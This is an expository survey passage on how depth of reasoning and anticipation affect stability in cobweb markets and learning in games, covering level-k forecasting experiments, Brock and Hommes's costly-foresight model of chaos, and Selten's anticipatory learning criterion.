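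Bao and Duffy also timed the first forecast. People in groups took about a minute with the two shallower slopes and about a minute and a half with the two steeper ones. Bao and Duffy attribute the extra time to the mental effort of allowing for other people's reasoning. However, single forecasters also took longer with steeper slopes, from 53 seconds at −0.5 to 149 seconds at −4, so harder arithmetic could explain much of the increase. Despite the extra thought, groups with a slope of −4 earned only half of the possible maximum, compared with 87 per cent for single forecasters.

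### Why one more step can help or harm

When people both learn from prices and reason ahead, the two processes can interfere. In Evans and colleagues' model, which combines them, markets always converge when the slope is between −1 and 1 and never converge when it is above 1. Below −1, the outcome depends on how deeply people reason and how quickly their anchor moves.

Suppose all forecasters take k steps from a shared anchor, which lies at a distance d from equilibrium. Their forecasts are then at a distance of αᵏd and the price is at αᵏ⁺¹d. If the anchor next moves a fraction φ of the way towards that price, its new distance from equilibrium is

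(1 − φ + φαᵏ⁺¹)d

The market converges if the expression in brackets is between −1 and 1. The table applies this condition to α = −2, ignoring the rule that prices cannot be negative.

| Everyone's depth | Multiplier each period | Converges if φ is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 3φ | below 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 + 3φ | never |
| 2 | 1 − 9φ | below 2/9 |
| 3 | 1 + 15φ | never |
| 4 | 1 − 33φ | below 2/33 |

A market of level-0 forecasters converges unless the anchor follows recent prices too closely. If everybody takes one more step, the market can't converge. With an anchor of 25, they all forecast 10, so the price is 40. The anchor then moves up towards 40, away from the equilibrium of 20. A second step makes convergence possible again, because the price is then below the equilibrium and pulls the anchor down. But the pull is so strong that the anchor must move slowly to avoid overshooting.

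Forecasters who reason at different depths can cancel out each other's errors. If two of three people forecast 25 and the third takes one step and forecasts 10, the average forecast and the price are both 20, so the market is in equilibrium even though nobody forecast 20. If half of the forecasters were at level 0 and half at level 1, the average would be 17.5 and the price 25, so the anchor would stay at 25.

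An experiment with two linked guessing games supports this account. In *Planar Beauty Contests*, Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2019) asked groups of ten to guess two numbers at once for 15 rounds. The target for the first number depended on the group's average guess for it, and the target for the second depended on both averages. The slope of a target's response to its own average was below −1 in one version and above 1 in another.

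Groups reliably found the equilibrium when the steep slope was negative, but ended up at the edge of the permitted range when it was positive. Anufriev and colleagues could explain both results with adaptive learning or with a mixture of levels, but not with a single level for everybody, which predicts that neither version would converge.

### Depths that change over time

Forecasters in the model of Evans and colleagues can also change depth. The larger a forecaster's error, the more likely she is to switch to the depth that would have best predicted the latest price. When the slope is between −1 and 1 and the anchor stays fixed, forecasters keep switching to greater depths. With a slope of −2, the market settles only if forecasters stay at fairly low depths, because deeper forecasts soon hit zero or the highest possible price.

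Changes in reasoning depth can keep prices moving indefinitely. Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2024), in *Online Appendix A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, simulated a market with a slope of −2 and a fixed anchor. The best depth switched between 0 and 1, and prices appeared to settle into an 11-period cycle that was not centred on the equilibrium. When the anchor also adjusted in response to prices, the market quickly converged.

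In this example, changes in reasoning sustain the cycle and adaptive learning ends it, the reverse of the damping view. But it is a weak example of deep reasoning, because the depths that do best are 0 and 1. It is also a single simulation, and other settings at the same slope can produce convergence or growing swings.

### Markets with announced changes

Evans and colleagues tested the model in the same experiment as the positive-feedback markets described in the previous section. The experiment's other markets also had six forecasters each, with slopes of −0.9 or −2. The table shows how often the price was within 3 of its equilibrium. The figures for later rounds cover only the markets in which the experimenters announced a change for round 20.

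| Rounds | Slope −0.9 | Slope −2 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 76% | 26% | 48% |
| 6–10 | 97% | 48% | 88% |
| 11–19 | 96% | 73% | 94% |
| 21–25 | 79% | 35% | 74% |
| 26–30 | 100% | 64% | 94% |
| 31–38 | 100% | 84% | 89% |

Markets with a slope of −2 were the slowest to settle both before and after the announcement, and some never did. Markets with a slope of −0.9 settled sooner than those with a slope of 0.5, even though each step of reasoning removes only a tenth of the distance to equilibrium at −0.9 and half of it at 0.5. One possible explanation is that people reason to different depths. When the slope is negative, people at neighbouring levels err in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancel, whereas they all err in the same direction when it is positive.

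The announcement makes levels easy to tell apart when the slope is −2. As μ rises from 60 to 90, the equilibrium moves from 20 to 30. If the anchor is 20, a level-1 forecaster predicts 90 − 40 = 50. A level-2 forecaster calculates −10 and so enters zero, and a level-3 forecaster predicts 90.

In one market that Evans and colleagues examined, four of the six participants forecast on alternate sides of the equilibrium after the announcement, even though prices had been steady for many rounds. Some economists had doubted that people reason in such swings. Angeletos and Sastry suspected that the swings were an unintended flaw in level-k theory and revised the theory to remove them.

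The researchers could classify 50 to 70 per cent of participants, and few of these reasoned several steps ahead. At the first announcement, 7 per cent of participants were at level 0, 24 per cent at level 1, 6 per cent at level 2 and 3 per cent at level 3, while 25 per cent were close to the new equilibrium. These figures pool all three slopes and count forecasts within 3 of a predicted value. By the second announcement, the equilibrium group had grown to 38 per cent and level 1 had shrunk to 14 per cent, while levels 2 and 3 together still made up only about 8 per cent. Participants near the equilibrium may have reasoned through many steps or solved the price equation directly.

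Response times give the classification some support. In announcement rounds, people whose forecasts matched level 3 took significantly longer than people at level 0. In the exit survey, participants on average rated the equations and their own estimate of the average forecast as more important to themselves than to others. This is consistent with the assumption in level-k theory that people think others reason less than they do.

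Forecasters who reason more deeply than others can miss the price by a wide margin and earn nothing. If the average forecast after the announcement is 30, the price is also 30, and a level-3 forecaster who predicted 90 has missed by 60. Forecasters earned nothing if they missed by more than about 4. In markets with a slope of −2, 46 of 90 participants changed their depth in the round after the first announcement. They had missed by 23 points on average, compared with 15 for those who kept the same depth. Some of the deepest reasoners reduced their depth.

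One participant created an unplanned test of how depth of reasoning responds to surprises. In a market with a slope of 0.5 that had already converged, the participant entered 500, the highest number the program allowed, for four rounds in a row. After the first surprise, the other five adapted by following recent prices, much as level-0 forecasters would. When the participant returned to ordinary forecasts, the others missed badly once more, then chose forecasts at or between levels 1 and 2. Evans and colleagues interpret this as people adjusting their depth to whatever had just worked.

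The evidence for such well-aimed switching is weakest at a slope of −2, where the theory most depends on it. If those who changed depth had chosen at random, about a quarter would have picked the depth that would have been best in the previous round. At a slope of −2, 35 per cent picked it after the first announcement and 24 per cent after the second, compared with 40 and 68 per cent at a slope of −0.9. The figures also depend on how the researchers define the anchor. When they used the average of the last four prices instead of the last two, the figures for −2 rose to 48 and 30 per cent.

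The combined model also doesn't describe prices much better than equilibrium does when the slope is −2. Across the eight markets with two announcements, its mean squared error was 48, compared with 52 for a forecaster who always predicts the equilibrium. The researchers fitted the model's two settings separately to each market, while the equilibrium forecast has no settings to fit. The model's component parts did worse on their own, with errors of 63 for adaptive learning and 423 for fixed depths with a moving anchor. With a slope of −0.9, the combined model's error was less than half that of the equilibrium forecast.

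### Users who reason ahead on a learning platform

A similar calculation applies when people respond to an algorithm that learns from their data. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies systems such as a lender's credit-scoring model. The lender fits the model to applicants' data, applicants alter their data to improve their scores, and the lender refits the model. A level-1 applicant responds to the current model. A level-2 applicant expects everyone else to do that, predicts the refitted model, and responds to that instead.

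The researchers prove that deeper reasoning speeds up convergence. Let q measure how strongly applicants' responses to one version of the model can affect the next. Each refit multiplies the model's distance from its resting point by at most q if everyone is at level 1, and by at most qᵏ if everyone is at level k. With q = 0.5, each refit leaves at most 0.5 of the distance for a level-1 population, 0.25 for a level-2 population and 0.375 for an even mixture of the two. In simulations using credit data, convergence was faster when 90 per cent of applicants were at level 2 than when 50 or 10 per cent were.

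The resting point is the same at every depth of reasoning, so applicants gain nothing in the long run by outthinking each other. They can shift it in their favour only by coordinating how they alter their data, and only if their aims overlap with the lender's in the right way.

The guarantee requires q to be below 1, however deeply people reason. In the cobweb market, this condition corresponds to a slope between −1 and 1, where extra steps also bring forecasts to equilibrium sooner. The theorem does not cover populations that react more strongly, including those in the range where further steps overshoot.

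## Costly foresight: how a choice between smart and simple rules can produce chaos

In the markets of the previous section, forecasters could reason as far ahead as they liked for free. If a good forecast takes time or money, growers will use it only while it earns them more than it costs. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) shows that this can keep prices moving forever without repeating. In its cobweb market, growers choose each period between a perfect forecast of the next price, which costs C, and a free forecast that repeats the last price. The perfect forecast steadies the market when enough growers use it, but once the market is steady, growers have little reason to pay for it.

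### Prices, profits and switching

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out the version with straight-line supply and demand. At a price p, buyers want a − dp units. A grower who forecasts a price f supplies sf units. If a share n of growers buy the perfect forecast and the last price was q, supply equals demand when

a − dp = nsp + (1 − n)sq

which gives the price equation

p = (a − (1 − n)sq)/(d + ns)

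The equilibrium price is a/(d + s), and each period multiplies the price's distance from it by

−(1 − n)s/(d + ns)

With s = 1.35 and d = 0.5, this multiplier is −2.7 if no growers buy the forecast, about −0.57 if half do, and zero if all do.

Growers then compare profits. Supplying sf units costs sf²/2 to produce, so a grower with forecast f earns sfp − sf²/2. That comes to sp²/2 with perfect foresight and sq(2p − q)/2 with the free forecast. The difference is

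G = (s/2)(p − q)²

Foresight is therefore worth more the further the free forecast misses, and it covers its cost once the miss exceeds √(2C/s). The share of growers who buy the perfect forecast for the next period is

n = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G − C)))

The intensity of choice, β, measures how sharply growers respond to a difference in profit. If β is zero, half of them use each rule regardless of profit. If foresight yields 1 more in profit than the simple rule, after subtracting its cost, 73 per cent of growers choose it when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 5.

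### One trip round the loop

The table applies these formulas to the settings Hommes uses in his illustration: s = 1.35, d = 0.5, C = 1 and β = 5. The price starts 0.1 above equilibrium, with almost everyone using the free forecast.

| Period | Price's distance from equilibrium | Value of foresight, before its cost of 1 | Share buying it for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0.7% |
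| 1 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 2.44 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.0004 | 0.00 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

Near equilibrium, the last price predicts the next one well, so few growers pay for foresight. But when most growers rely on this free forecast, the market is unstable, and each price swing is more than twice the size of the one before. By period 3 the free forecast is off by 1.9, and foresight earns more than twice what it costs. Nearly all growers then buy it, and the price returns almost exactly to equilibrium.

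In period 4 the free forecast is still wrong, because it repeats the low price of period 3. The extra profit from foresight just covers its cost, and half of the growers keep using it. In period 5 foresight adds nothing to their profit, and they drop it.

In the next loop, the price stays within 0.1 of equilibrium for seven periods, then swings to 0.84 below it in period 13, when 40 per cent of growers buy the forecast. That is enough to stop the swings from growing, but not to end them at once. The price then rises to 0.66 above equilibrium, 93 per cent of growers buy the forecast, and the price comes back only to within 0.04 of equilibrium. This time the calm lasts just two periods. The length of each calm spell depends on how close the last correction brought the price to equilibrium, which depends on how large the swing had become.

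### When the equilibrium loses its stability

Three conditions must hold for this to happen. Supply must respond more strongly to price than demand does (s greater than d), which makes the market unstable when everyone uses the free forecast. Foresight must cost something, and the intensity of choice must exceed a critical value.

At equilibrium both forecasts are correct, so foresight is pure expense and only a share 1/(1 + exp(βC)) of growers buy it. The equilibrium is stable if this share is above (s − d)/2s, which is 31 per cent in the example. If foresight is free, half of the growers use it and the condition always holds. If it has a cost, the share falls as β rises, and the equilibrium becomes unstable when

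β > (1/C) × ln((s + d)/(s − d))

With the settings in the table, the critical value is just under 0.78. Raising the cost of foresight lowers this value, so it has the same effect as making growers more alert.

Just above the critical value, the price alternates between two levels. As β rises further, this two-period cycle becomes unstable, and at high values the price becomes chaotic. Hommes and Brock proved that chaotic paths exist for more than a few isolated values of β, and Hommes's simulations suggest that when β is 5, the market ends up on a chaotic path from almost any starting point.

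The chaos vanishes if β is infinite. All growers then buy foresight at the same time, the price reaches equilibrium exactly, and it stays there because the free forecast is now always right. A small shock to demand is enough to restart the swings. When β is finite, the swings continue without a shock because a few growers always keep the free forecast and the price never quite reaches equilibrium.

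### Which kind of cleverness destabilises the market

Hommes describes the intensity of choice as a degree of rationality, because growers with a high β nearly always pick the rule that has just earned more. In that sense, more rational growers make the market less stable. Better forecasting, however, stabilises the market while growers use it. Without any foresight, the price swings in this example would grow by a factor of 2.7 each period until the price hit zero. Access to foresight keeps the swings within bounds but makes them harder to predict.

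Perfect foresight is very different from an extra step of level-k reasoning. Suppose the last price was 10 above equilibrium and half of the growers expect it again. If the other half have perfect foresight, the next price is 5.7 below equilibrium. If they instead reason one step ahead, assuming that everybody else expects the last price again, they forecast a price 27 below equilibrium, and the actual price is 23 above equilibrium. Perfect foresight is stabilising because it includes a correct belief about the mix of rules in use, which a fixed number of reasoning steps does not provide.

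Growers could also choose between rules more cleverly. In the original model they choose by last period's profits, although a grower who understood the loop would buy foresight before the large forecasting error. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, let growers choose by expected profit instead. The equilibrium loses stability at the same critical β, but the price swings are smaller. When β is infinite, the range of prices is multiplied by d/s, so it halves if s is twice d.

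If growers foresee their profits perfectly, a steady two-period cycle replaces the chaos. If those with the free forecast also use it to estimate their profits, smaller chaotic fluctuations can persist. Looking ahead therefore reduces the fluctuations but doesn't end them. When β is infinite, it even prevents the price from returning to equilibrium, because growers start buying foresight gradually and the price never jumps all the way back.

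This version needs an awkward assumption, because a grower who knew exactly what each rule would earn could work out the next price without buying the forecast. Brock and colleagues therefore imagine expert managers who announce the profit they will deliver but keep their fee secret. They present the model as a theoretical benchmark rather than a realistic market.

In their simulations, free rules based on past prices stabilised the market more than costly foresight did. The researchers added rules that predict a return to the price from two, three, four and five periods earlier. Each new rule made the cycle longer and its swings smaller, and with all of them available the price settled at equilibrium. Together the rules behave like an average of past prices, which also steadies a cobweb market when growers learn adaptively. When the researchers instead added a single two-period rule that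 was cheaper than perfect foresight but not free, the two-period cycle persisted with smaller swings.

A related model allows a comparison between markets with and without foresight. In *Does eductive stability imply evolutionary stability?*, Hommes and Wagener (2009) gave growers three free rules: forecast the equilibrium price, a higher price, or a lower price. Prices could keep alternating between two levels even when the feedback slope was shallow enough for growers to reason their way to equilibrium in Guesnerie's sense, but no more complicated pattern was possible.

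Naimzada and Pireddu (2020), in *Rational expectations (may) lead to complex dynamics in a Muthian cobweb model*, added growers who pay for perfect foresight. These growers made the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions, but they also made chaos possible, which it had not been without them. When no one has foresight, a higher price in one period always means a lower price in the next. This relationship can fail once foresight is available, because a very large deviation makes foresight profitable and brings the price back close to equilibrium. This is good evidence that sophisticated players can make a group's behaviour more complex, even though they also help to stabilise the equilibrium.

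### Switching between rules in the laboratory

*A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2018) tested whether people switch between rules as the theory assumes. The experiment put 80 people recruited in Sydney, most of them economics and finance undergraduates, into groups of ten. In each of 40 rounds, everyone chose either option A, which stands for the costly stabilising rule, or option B, which stands for the cheap destabilising one.

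A hidden number x represented the price's distance from equilibrium. Each round, x was set to 2.1 times its previous value times the share of the group choosing B, plus a small shock. It therefore tended to grow when more than about 48 per cent chose B and to shrink when fewer did. As x moved away from zero, option A paid more and option B paid less, so A paid more than B once x² exceeded A's cost. Participants saw what both options had earned in past rounds but did not see x or the equations. They all played one block of rounds with A's cost set at 8 and another with it set at 0.1.

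When the cost was high, all eight groups began much as the theory predicts. The hidden number, x, climbed for several rounds and then crashed, two or three times in the first half of the block. Its multiplier was positive, as in models of asset markets, so x stayed on one side of zero and the swings looked like bubbles. In the second half the pattern disappeared, and x moved irregularly around a value well above zero. When the cost was low, x stayed close to a small positive value. Its standard deviation was between 1.1 and 1.5 in the high-cost groups and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the low-cost groups.

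The formula for the shares fitted the choices in every group reasonably well, but the estimated intensity of choice differed greatly between the two conditions. It was 5.7 for the low-cost groups taken together and 0.12 for the high-cost groups, and the lower value is low enough for play to settle. Average profit differences were similar in the two conditions, so the size of the payoffs does not readily explain the difference in intensity.

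Two larger groups of 33 people then played 60 rounds with the high cost throughout. Their estimated intensity of choice was high enough to produce instability in the first ten rounds, but it fell below the threshold when the researchers included the next ten, and it kept falling. The standard deviation of the gap between the two options' profits also fell, from about 5 in the first 20 rounds to about 3 in the last 20.

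Anufriev and colleagues suggest that people stopped chasing past profits once they saw how poorly those profits predicted future ones, and that this made the group's behaviour more stable. An earlier experiment, reported in *Microfoundations for switching behavior in heterogeneous agent models* (Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra, 2016), supports this reading. Participants, whose choices did not affect the payoffs, responded more strongly to past payoffs when these followed a clearer pattern.

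The theory treats β as a fixed trait, so these results weaken its prediction of lasting chaos. They are much weaker evidence about foresight itself, because participants pressed one of two lettered buttons and never made a forecast. The experiments test how people switch between rules, not whether they would pay to reason more deeply.

### What the perfect forecaster has to know

The usual objection to the model is to its perfect forecast. To calculate the next price, a grower needs to know supply, demand, the last price and n, the share of growers using each rule. Hommes acknowledges that this amounts to perfect knowledge of everyone else's beliefs and treats C as the cost of the effort needed to acquire it, but doesn't explain how anybody could acquire it.

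Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, makes a similar criticism of macroeconomics. In models where people differ, rational expectations require them to forecast prices by forecasting the distribution of the whole population, for instance across levels of wealth. Moll considers this unrealistic and argues that economists should replace the assumption.

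One reply is that the loop does not depend on such knowledge, because the costly rule can forecast the equilibrium price, which requires knowing supply and demand but not other growers' rules. Hommes reports similar results when growers choose between this rule and adaptive expectations, which move part of the way towards each new price. Hommes, Huang and Wang (2005), in *A robust rational route to randomness in a simple asset pricing model*, found the same route to irregular prices in an asset market where traders chose between a costly forecast based on fundamental value and free trend-following. The exact switching formula does not seem essential either. Branch and McGough (2006), in *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, used one from evolutionary theory, in which a rule spreads according to its relative success, and still found complex price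 paths.

The market is harder to stabilise when the costly rule is simply to forecast the equilibrium price, rather than perfect foresight. If growers choose between that forecast and repeating the last price, each period multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −(1 − n)s/d. With the settings in the table, 63 per cent of growers would have to use the costly rule to make the equilibrium stable, compared with 31 per cent under perfect foresight. At equilibrium no more than half ever do, so the market is unstable at every intensity of choice, even if the forecast is free.

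## Anticipating the other side's next move: Selten's learning model

The economist Reinhard Selten proved the clearest theorem supporting the damping view. In his model, two groups gradually adapt to each other. Their choices spiral away from a mixed equilibrium if each group reacts to what the other did last, but can spiral towards it if each predicts the other's next adjustment and reacts to that.

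Selten's players need much less foresight than the perfect forecasters in Brock and Hommes's cobweb market. They predict only one small shift, and their prediction is slightly wrong. Anticipation stabilises play when the two sides' interests conflict, but drives play away from a mixed equilibrium faster when their interests agree.

### Two populations that chase each other

Selten circulated the model in 1988 and published it in 1991. Two large populations play a game repeatedly, and each person faces changing opponents from the other population. Everyone in a population uses the same mixed strategy, which becomes public one period later. All players know both populations' payoffs.

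In the preliminary version of the model, players respond to the other side's last strategy by raising the probability of choices that do well against it and lowering the probability of the others. They move only part of the way toward a best response, rather than switching to it at once.

Matching pennies shows what happens. Members of one population, the matchers, win if both players show the same side of a coin. Members of the other, the mismatchers, win if the sides differ. In the only equilibrium, both populations show Heads half of the time. Let u be the amount by which the matchers' probability of Heads exceeds one half, and v the same for the mismatchers. When v is positive, Heads pays the matchers better than Tails, so u rises. When u is positive, Heads pays the mismatchers worse, so v falls. With suitably scaled payoffs, the values after one more round are

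u′ = u + ηv

v′ = v − ηu

where η is the speed of adjustment. Squaring both lines and adding them gives

u′² + v′² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, this factor is about 1.005. One trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37 per cent.

If u and v are plotted with the equilibrium at the centre, each shift is at right angles to the line from the centre to the current point. A straight step in that direction always ends slightly outside the circle it started on, so the path spirals outward. Slower adjustment makes the spiral more gradual but does not reverse it.

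### What anticipation changes

In Selten's second version, players use the preliminary model to predict the other side's next strategy, then adjust to the prediction. The matchers expect v − ηu and the mismatchers expect u + ηv, so

u′ = u + η(v − ηu)

v′ = v − η(u + ηv)

Each line has a new term, −η²u or −η²v, that pulls the population back towards one half. Suppose the matchers show Heads 60 per cent of the time and the mismatchers 50 per cent. Matchers who look only at the last round have no reason to change. Those who anticipate the next round expect the mismatchers to drop to 49 per cent, so they move to 59.9 per cent before the mismatchers have begun to exploit them.

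The squared distance is now multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴ each round. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5 per cent each round, or by 27 per cent in one trip around the equilibrium. The correction works only if players adjust slowly enough, which in this example means η must be below 1. At higher speeds, the anticipating players overshoot.

### The general criterion

The same calculation works for games with more than two choices. Let u and v now be lists of deviations from equilibrium, one number for each choice. Let A be the matrix that turns the second population's deviations into shifts by the first, and B the matrix that does the reverse. Both come from the payoff matrices. Without anticipation,

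u′ = u + ηAv

v′ = v + ηBu

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a list that it does not otherwise change. Suppose μ is an eigenvalue of the product AB, so that ABu = μu for some u. If v = Bu/√μ, then Av = √μu and Bu = √μv, so one round multiplies both u and v by 1 + η√μ. Taking the other square root gives 1 − η√μ. The multipliers without anticipation are therefore

1 ± η√μ

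With anticipation, the first population responds to v + ηBu instead of v. This adds η²ABu, which equals η²μu, and the second population's shift changes in the same way. The multipliers become

1 ± η√μ + η²μ

In matching pennies, μ is −1. Whenever μ is negative, √μ is imaginary, so play circles the equilibrium. The squared size of the multipliers is 1 + η²|μ| without anticipation and 1 − η²|μ| + η⁴μ² with it. Anticipation therefore turns an outward spiral into an inward one if η²|μ| is below 1.

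If μ is positive, one of the multipliers is above 1 even without anticipation, and anticipation raises it further. If μ is not real, one of its square roots has a positive real part, which makes play diverge at a rate proportional to η. The anticipation term is proportional to η², so when adjustment is slow it is too small to stop the divergence.

This is why Selten's criterion requires negative eigenvalues. When adjustment is slow enough, the criterion is necessary and sufficient for local stability, meaning convergence from starting points near the equilibrium. It may not apply to groups that start far away.

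Selten shows that three classes of games meet the criterion. The first is games with two choices per side and no pure-strategy equilibrium. In these games A and B are single numbers with opposite signs, because one side wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid being matched. The second is zero-sum games, where B is the negative of A with its rows and columns swapped, so AB is the matrix equivalent of minus a square. In the third, one player earns a point for matching the other's choice and nothing otherwise, while the other player's payoff matrix is negative definite, which roughly means that that player tends to lose by being matched.

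The criterion covers some games that are not zero-sum. Selten splits each payoff into a part that depends only on one player's choice, a part that depends only on the other's, and an interaction effect that depends on the combination. Only the interaction effects matter for stability. The criterion roughly requires that combinations that are unusually good for one side tend to be unusually bad for the other. If the matchers received a bonus whenever the mismatchers showed Heads, the game would no longer be zero-sum, but the spiral would be the same.

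Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors is zero-sum and meets the criterion, but a game whose choices form a ring, as in the Mod Game, fails it if winners score points without taking any from the losers.

### Further steps, and players who take none

Selten's anticipating players predict how the other side will react to last period's strategies, but they consistently overlook that the other side is anticipating too. Selten shows that correcting this mistake does not change the criterion, at least for equilibria in which players use all of their choices.

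The multipliers show why, writing s for η√μ or −η√μ. Reacting to the last strategy gives a multiplier of 1 + s, and anticipation gives 1 + s + s². Anticipating the anticipation gives 1 + s + s² + s³, and so on. When adjustment is slow, s is small, so each new term is much smaller than the one before.

Players who do not anticipate have a larger effect. Suppose a share a of each population anticipates while the rest react to the other side's last strategy. The multipliers are then 1 ± η√μ + aη²μ. If μ is negative and adjustment is slow, play spirals inwards only if a exceeds a threshold slightly above one half. The table shows the distance from equilibrium in matching pennies, in percentage points, with η = 0.1.

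| Rounds | Nobody anticipates | Half anticipate | Everyone anticipates | Everyone anticipates the anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 10 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 27.0 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 44.5 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In this model, how many people anticipate rather than react matters more than how far ahead the deepest thinkers reason. When half of each population anticipates, play circles the equilibrium at an almost constant distance. Camerer and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of inexperienced players and three-quarters of experienced players anticipate in the beauty contest. If those shares also held in matching pennies, play would spiral outwards in inexperienced groups and inwards in experienced ones.

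### Games in which anticipation drives play away

Suppose drivers from two populations meet in pairs on narrow roads, and both drivers gain if they keep to the same side. If each population keeps left half of the time, neither has a reason to change, so this is a mixed equilibrium. But if one population begins to favour the left, the other does best to keep left. With the same scaling as before, μ is 1. At a speed of 0.1, a small shared preference for the left grows by 10 per cent a round without anticipation and by 11 per cent with it.

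Here the instability of the mixed equilibrium helps the drivers, who soon agree on a side. Anticipation moves them from that equilibrium towards a pure one faster, so it does not add the kind of complexity in which behaviour never settles.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, prove a general result of this kind for learning rules that need no knowledge of other players' payoffs. Their definition of stability allows play to stay near an equilibrium without converging to it. If a mixed equilibrium and its surroundings are stable in this sense, no small joint change can make every player better off, setting aside the parts of each player's payoff that their own choice cannot affect.

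In games with two choices per side, this condition reduces to Selten's. A joint shift of u and v changes the relevant part of one side's payoff in proportion to Auv and the other's in proportion to Buv. If A and B have the same sign, μ is positive because some joint shift benefits both sides, and if they have opposite signs, μ is negative because any joint shift that benefits one side hurts the other.

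Computer scientists have found a similar reversal in algorithms that learn to play games. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) compares two of them. Under multiplicative weights, a player keeps a weight for each choice, increases it more the better that choice would have done in the latest round, and plays choices in proportion to their weights. The optimistic version predicts that payoffs will change next round by as much as they just did, so it replaces the latest payoff with twice the latest payoff minus the one before. Unlike Selten's players, it extrapolates a trend without working out the other side's response.

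Cheung and Piliouras calculated whether the volume of a small cloud of starting points grows or shrinks as the algorithm runs. They measured volume using each choice's accumulated payoff rather than the probability that a player picks it. In zero-sum games, the cloud expands exponentially under the plain algorithm and shrinks under the optimistic one. In coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the plain algorithm shrinks the cloud and the optimistic one expands it. Expansion implies chaos in the sense that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially.

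Selten's model produces the same pattern near a mixed equilibrium. With two choices per side, the area of a small cloud is multiplied by the product of the two multipliers. This product is 1 − η²μ without anticipation and 1 + η²μ + η⁴μ² with anticipation. The table uses η = 0.1.

| | Matching pennies (μ = −1) | Choosing a side of the road (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without anticipation: distance | × 1.005 | × 1.10 in one direction, × 0.90 in another |
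| Without anticipation: area | × 1.010 | × 0.990 |
| With anticipation: distance | × 0.995 | × 1.11 in one direction, × 0.91 in another |
| With anticipation: area | × 0.990 | × 1.010 |

The coordination column shows why volume is an imperfect guide to stability. Without anticipation, the cloud's area shrinks, but the cloud stretches in one direction and play leaves the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras warn that a shrinking cloud does not guarantee stability. They also show that players' actual choices can be stable even if the cloud expands, provided those choices are close to pure strategies, which is where players in coordination games would like to end up. The result therefore shows that anticipation does not calm play in every game, but not that anticipating players in a coordination game would never settle.

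Their evidence against plain learning in zero-sum games is stronger. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, play can start arbitrarily close to the mixed equilibrium and still reach a state in which each player almost always makes one particular throw. Play stays near that state for a long time, leaves it, and repeatedly returns to such extremes. In these games, shallow learning produces complexity that anticipation removes, as the damping view holds.

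Most games are neither purely zero-sum nor purely coordination. A follow-up, *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020), extends the analysis to other games with two or more players and concludes that chaos is a substantial problem for learning in games and isn't confined to special cases.

### No rule works in every game

Players in Selten's model know the other side's payoffs, but people often do not. Later researchers have asked what players can achieve by anticipating the other side's moves when the only payoffs they know are their own.

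Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, start with players who continuously shift towards whichever choice currently has the highest payoff and remember only their current strategy. These players never converge to an equilibrium in which everyone randomizes over all their choices. Near such an equilibrium, the rates at which deviations grow or shrink add up to zero, so either some deviation grows or play circles the equilibrium without getting closer.

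Higher-order learning gives players extra memory. In the anticipatory version, each player keeps a running average of each choice's past payoffs and compares it with that choice's current payoff. If the current payoff is above the average, the player treats it as higher still, which approximates the payoff a short time ahead.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every isolated equilibrium in which all players mix over all choices, some higher-order rule with this general kind of memory converges to it from nearby. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. But every such rule fails to reach the unique mixed equilibrium of some game, which they construct by rescaling the payoffs in a known example.

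Selten's model has a simple version of the same difficulty. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 multiplies μ by 100, because μ comes from the product of two payoff matrices. In matching pennies, anticipating players with an adjustment speed of 0.1 spiral inwards at the original stakes, but at ten times the stakes they would have to adjust more slowly to do so.

Slower adjustment cannot solve the problem in general. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) construct pairs of games that differ in who interacts with whom. Any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one game in a pair cannot learn the mixed equilibrium of the other.

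Some equilibria also require strange learning rules. A sensible learner should end up playing a best response if payoffs stop changing. The researchers link this property to whether the rule's extra memory is stable on its own, and find that players can learn some mixed equilibria, such as the one in a coordination game with two choices, only if that memory is unstable. In the earlier paper, they call such rules unsuitable, if not irrational, as models of learning. Someone who wanted to calm play by anticipating the other side's moves would therefore need to know what kind of game they were in, and in some games would have to behave unreasonably.

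### What people do when the equilibrium is unstable

Experiments give Selten's theory partial support. Tang (1996), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games: An Experimental Study*, designed three games around it, in which each player had three choices. When the theory predicted stability, choice frequencies changed more smoothly and stayed closer to their overall average. But participants did not reach any of the Nash equilibria, even in the stable case.

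In a separate analysis of individual choices, a best reply to the other side's past play fitted participants' choices better than a best reply to its anticipated play, although Tang found that anticipation was not negligible. If fewer than half of the participants anticipated the other side's play, the calculation above suggests that anticipation alone could not have produced the stability.

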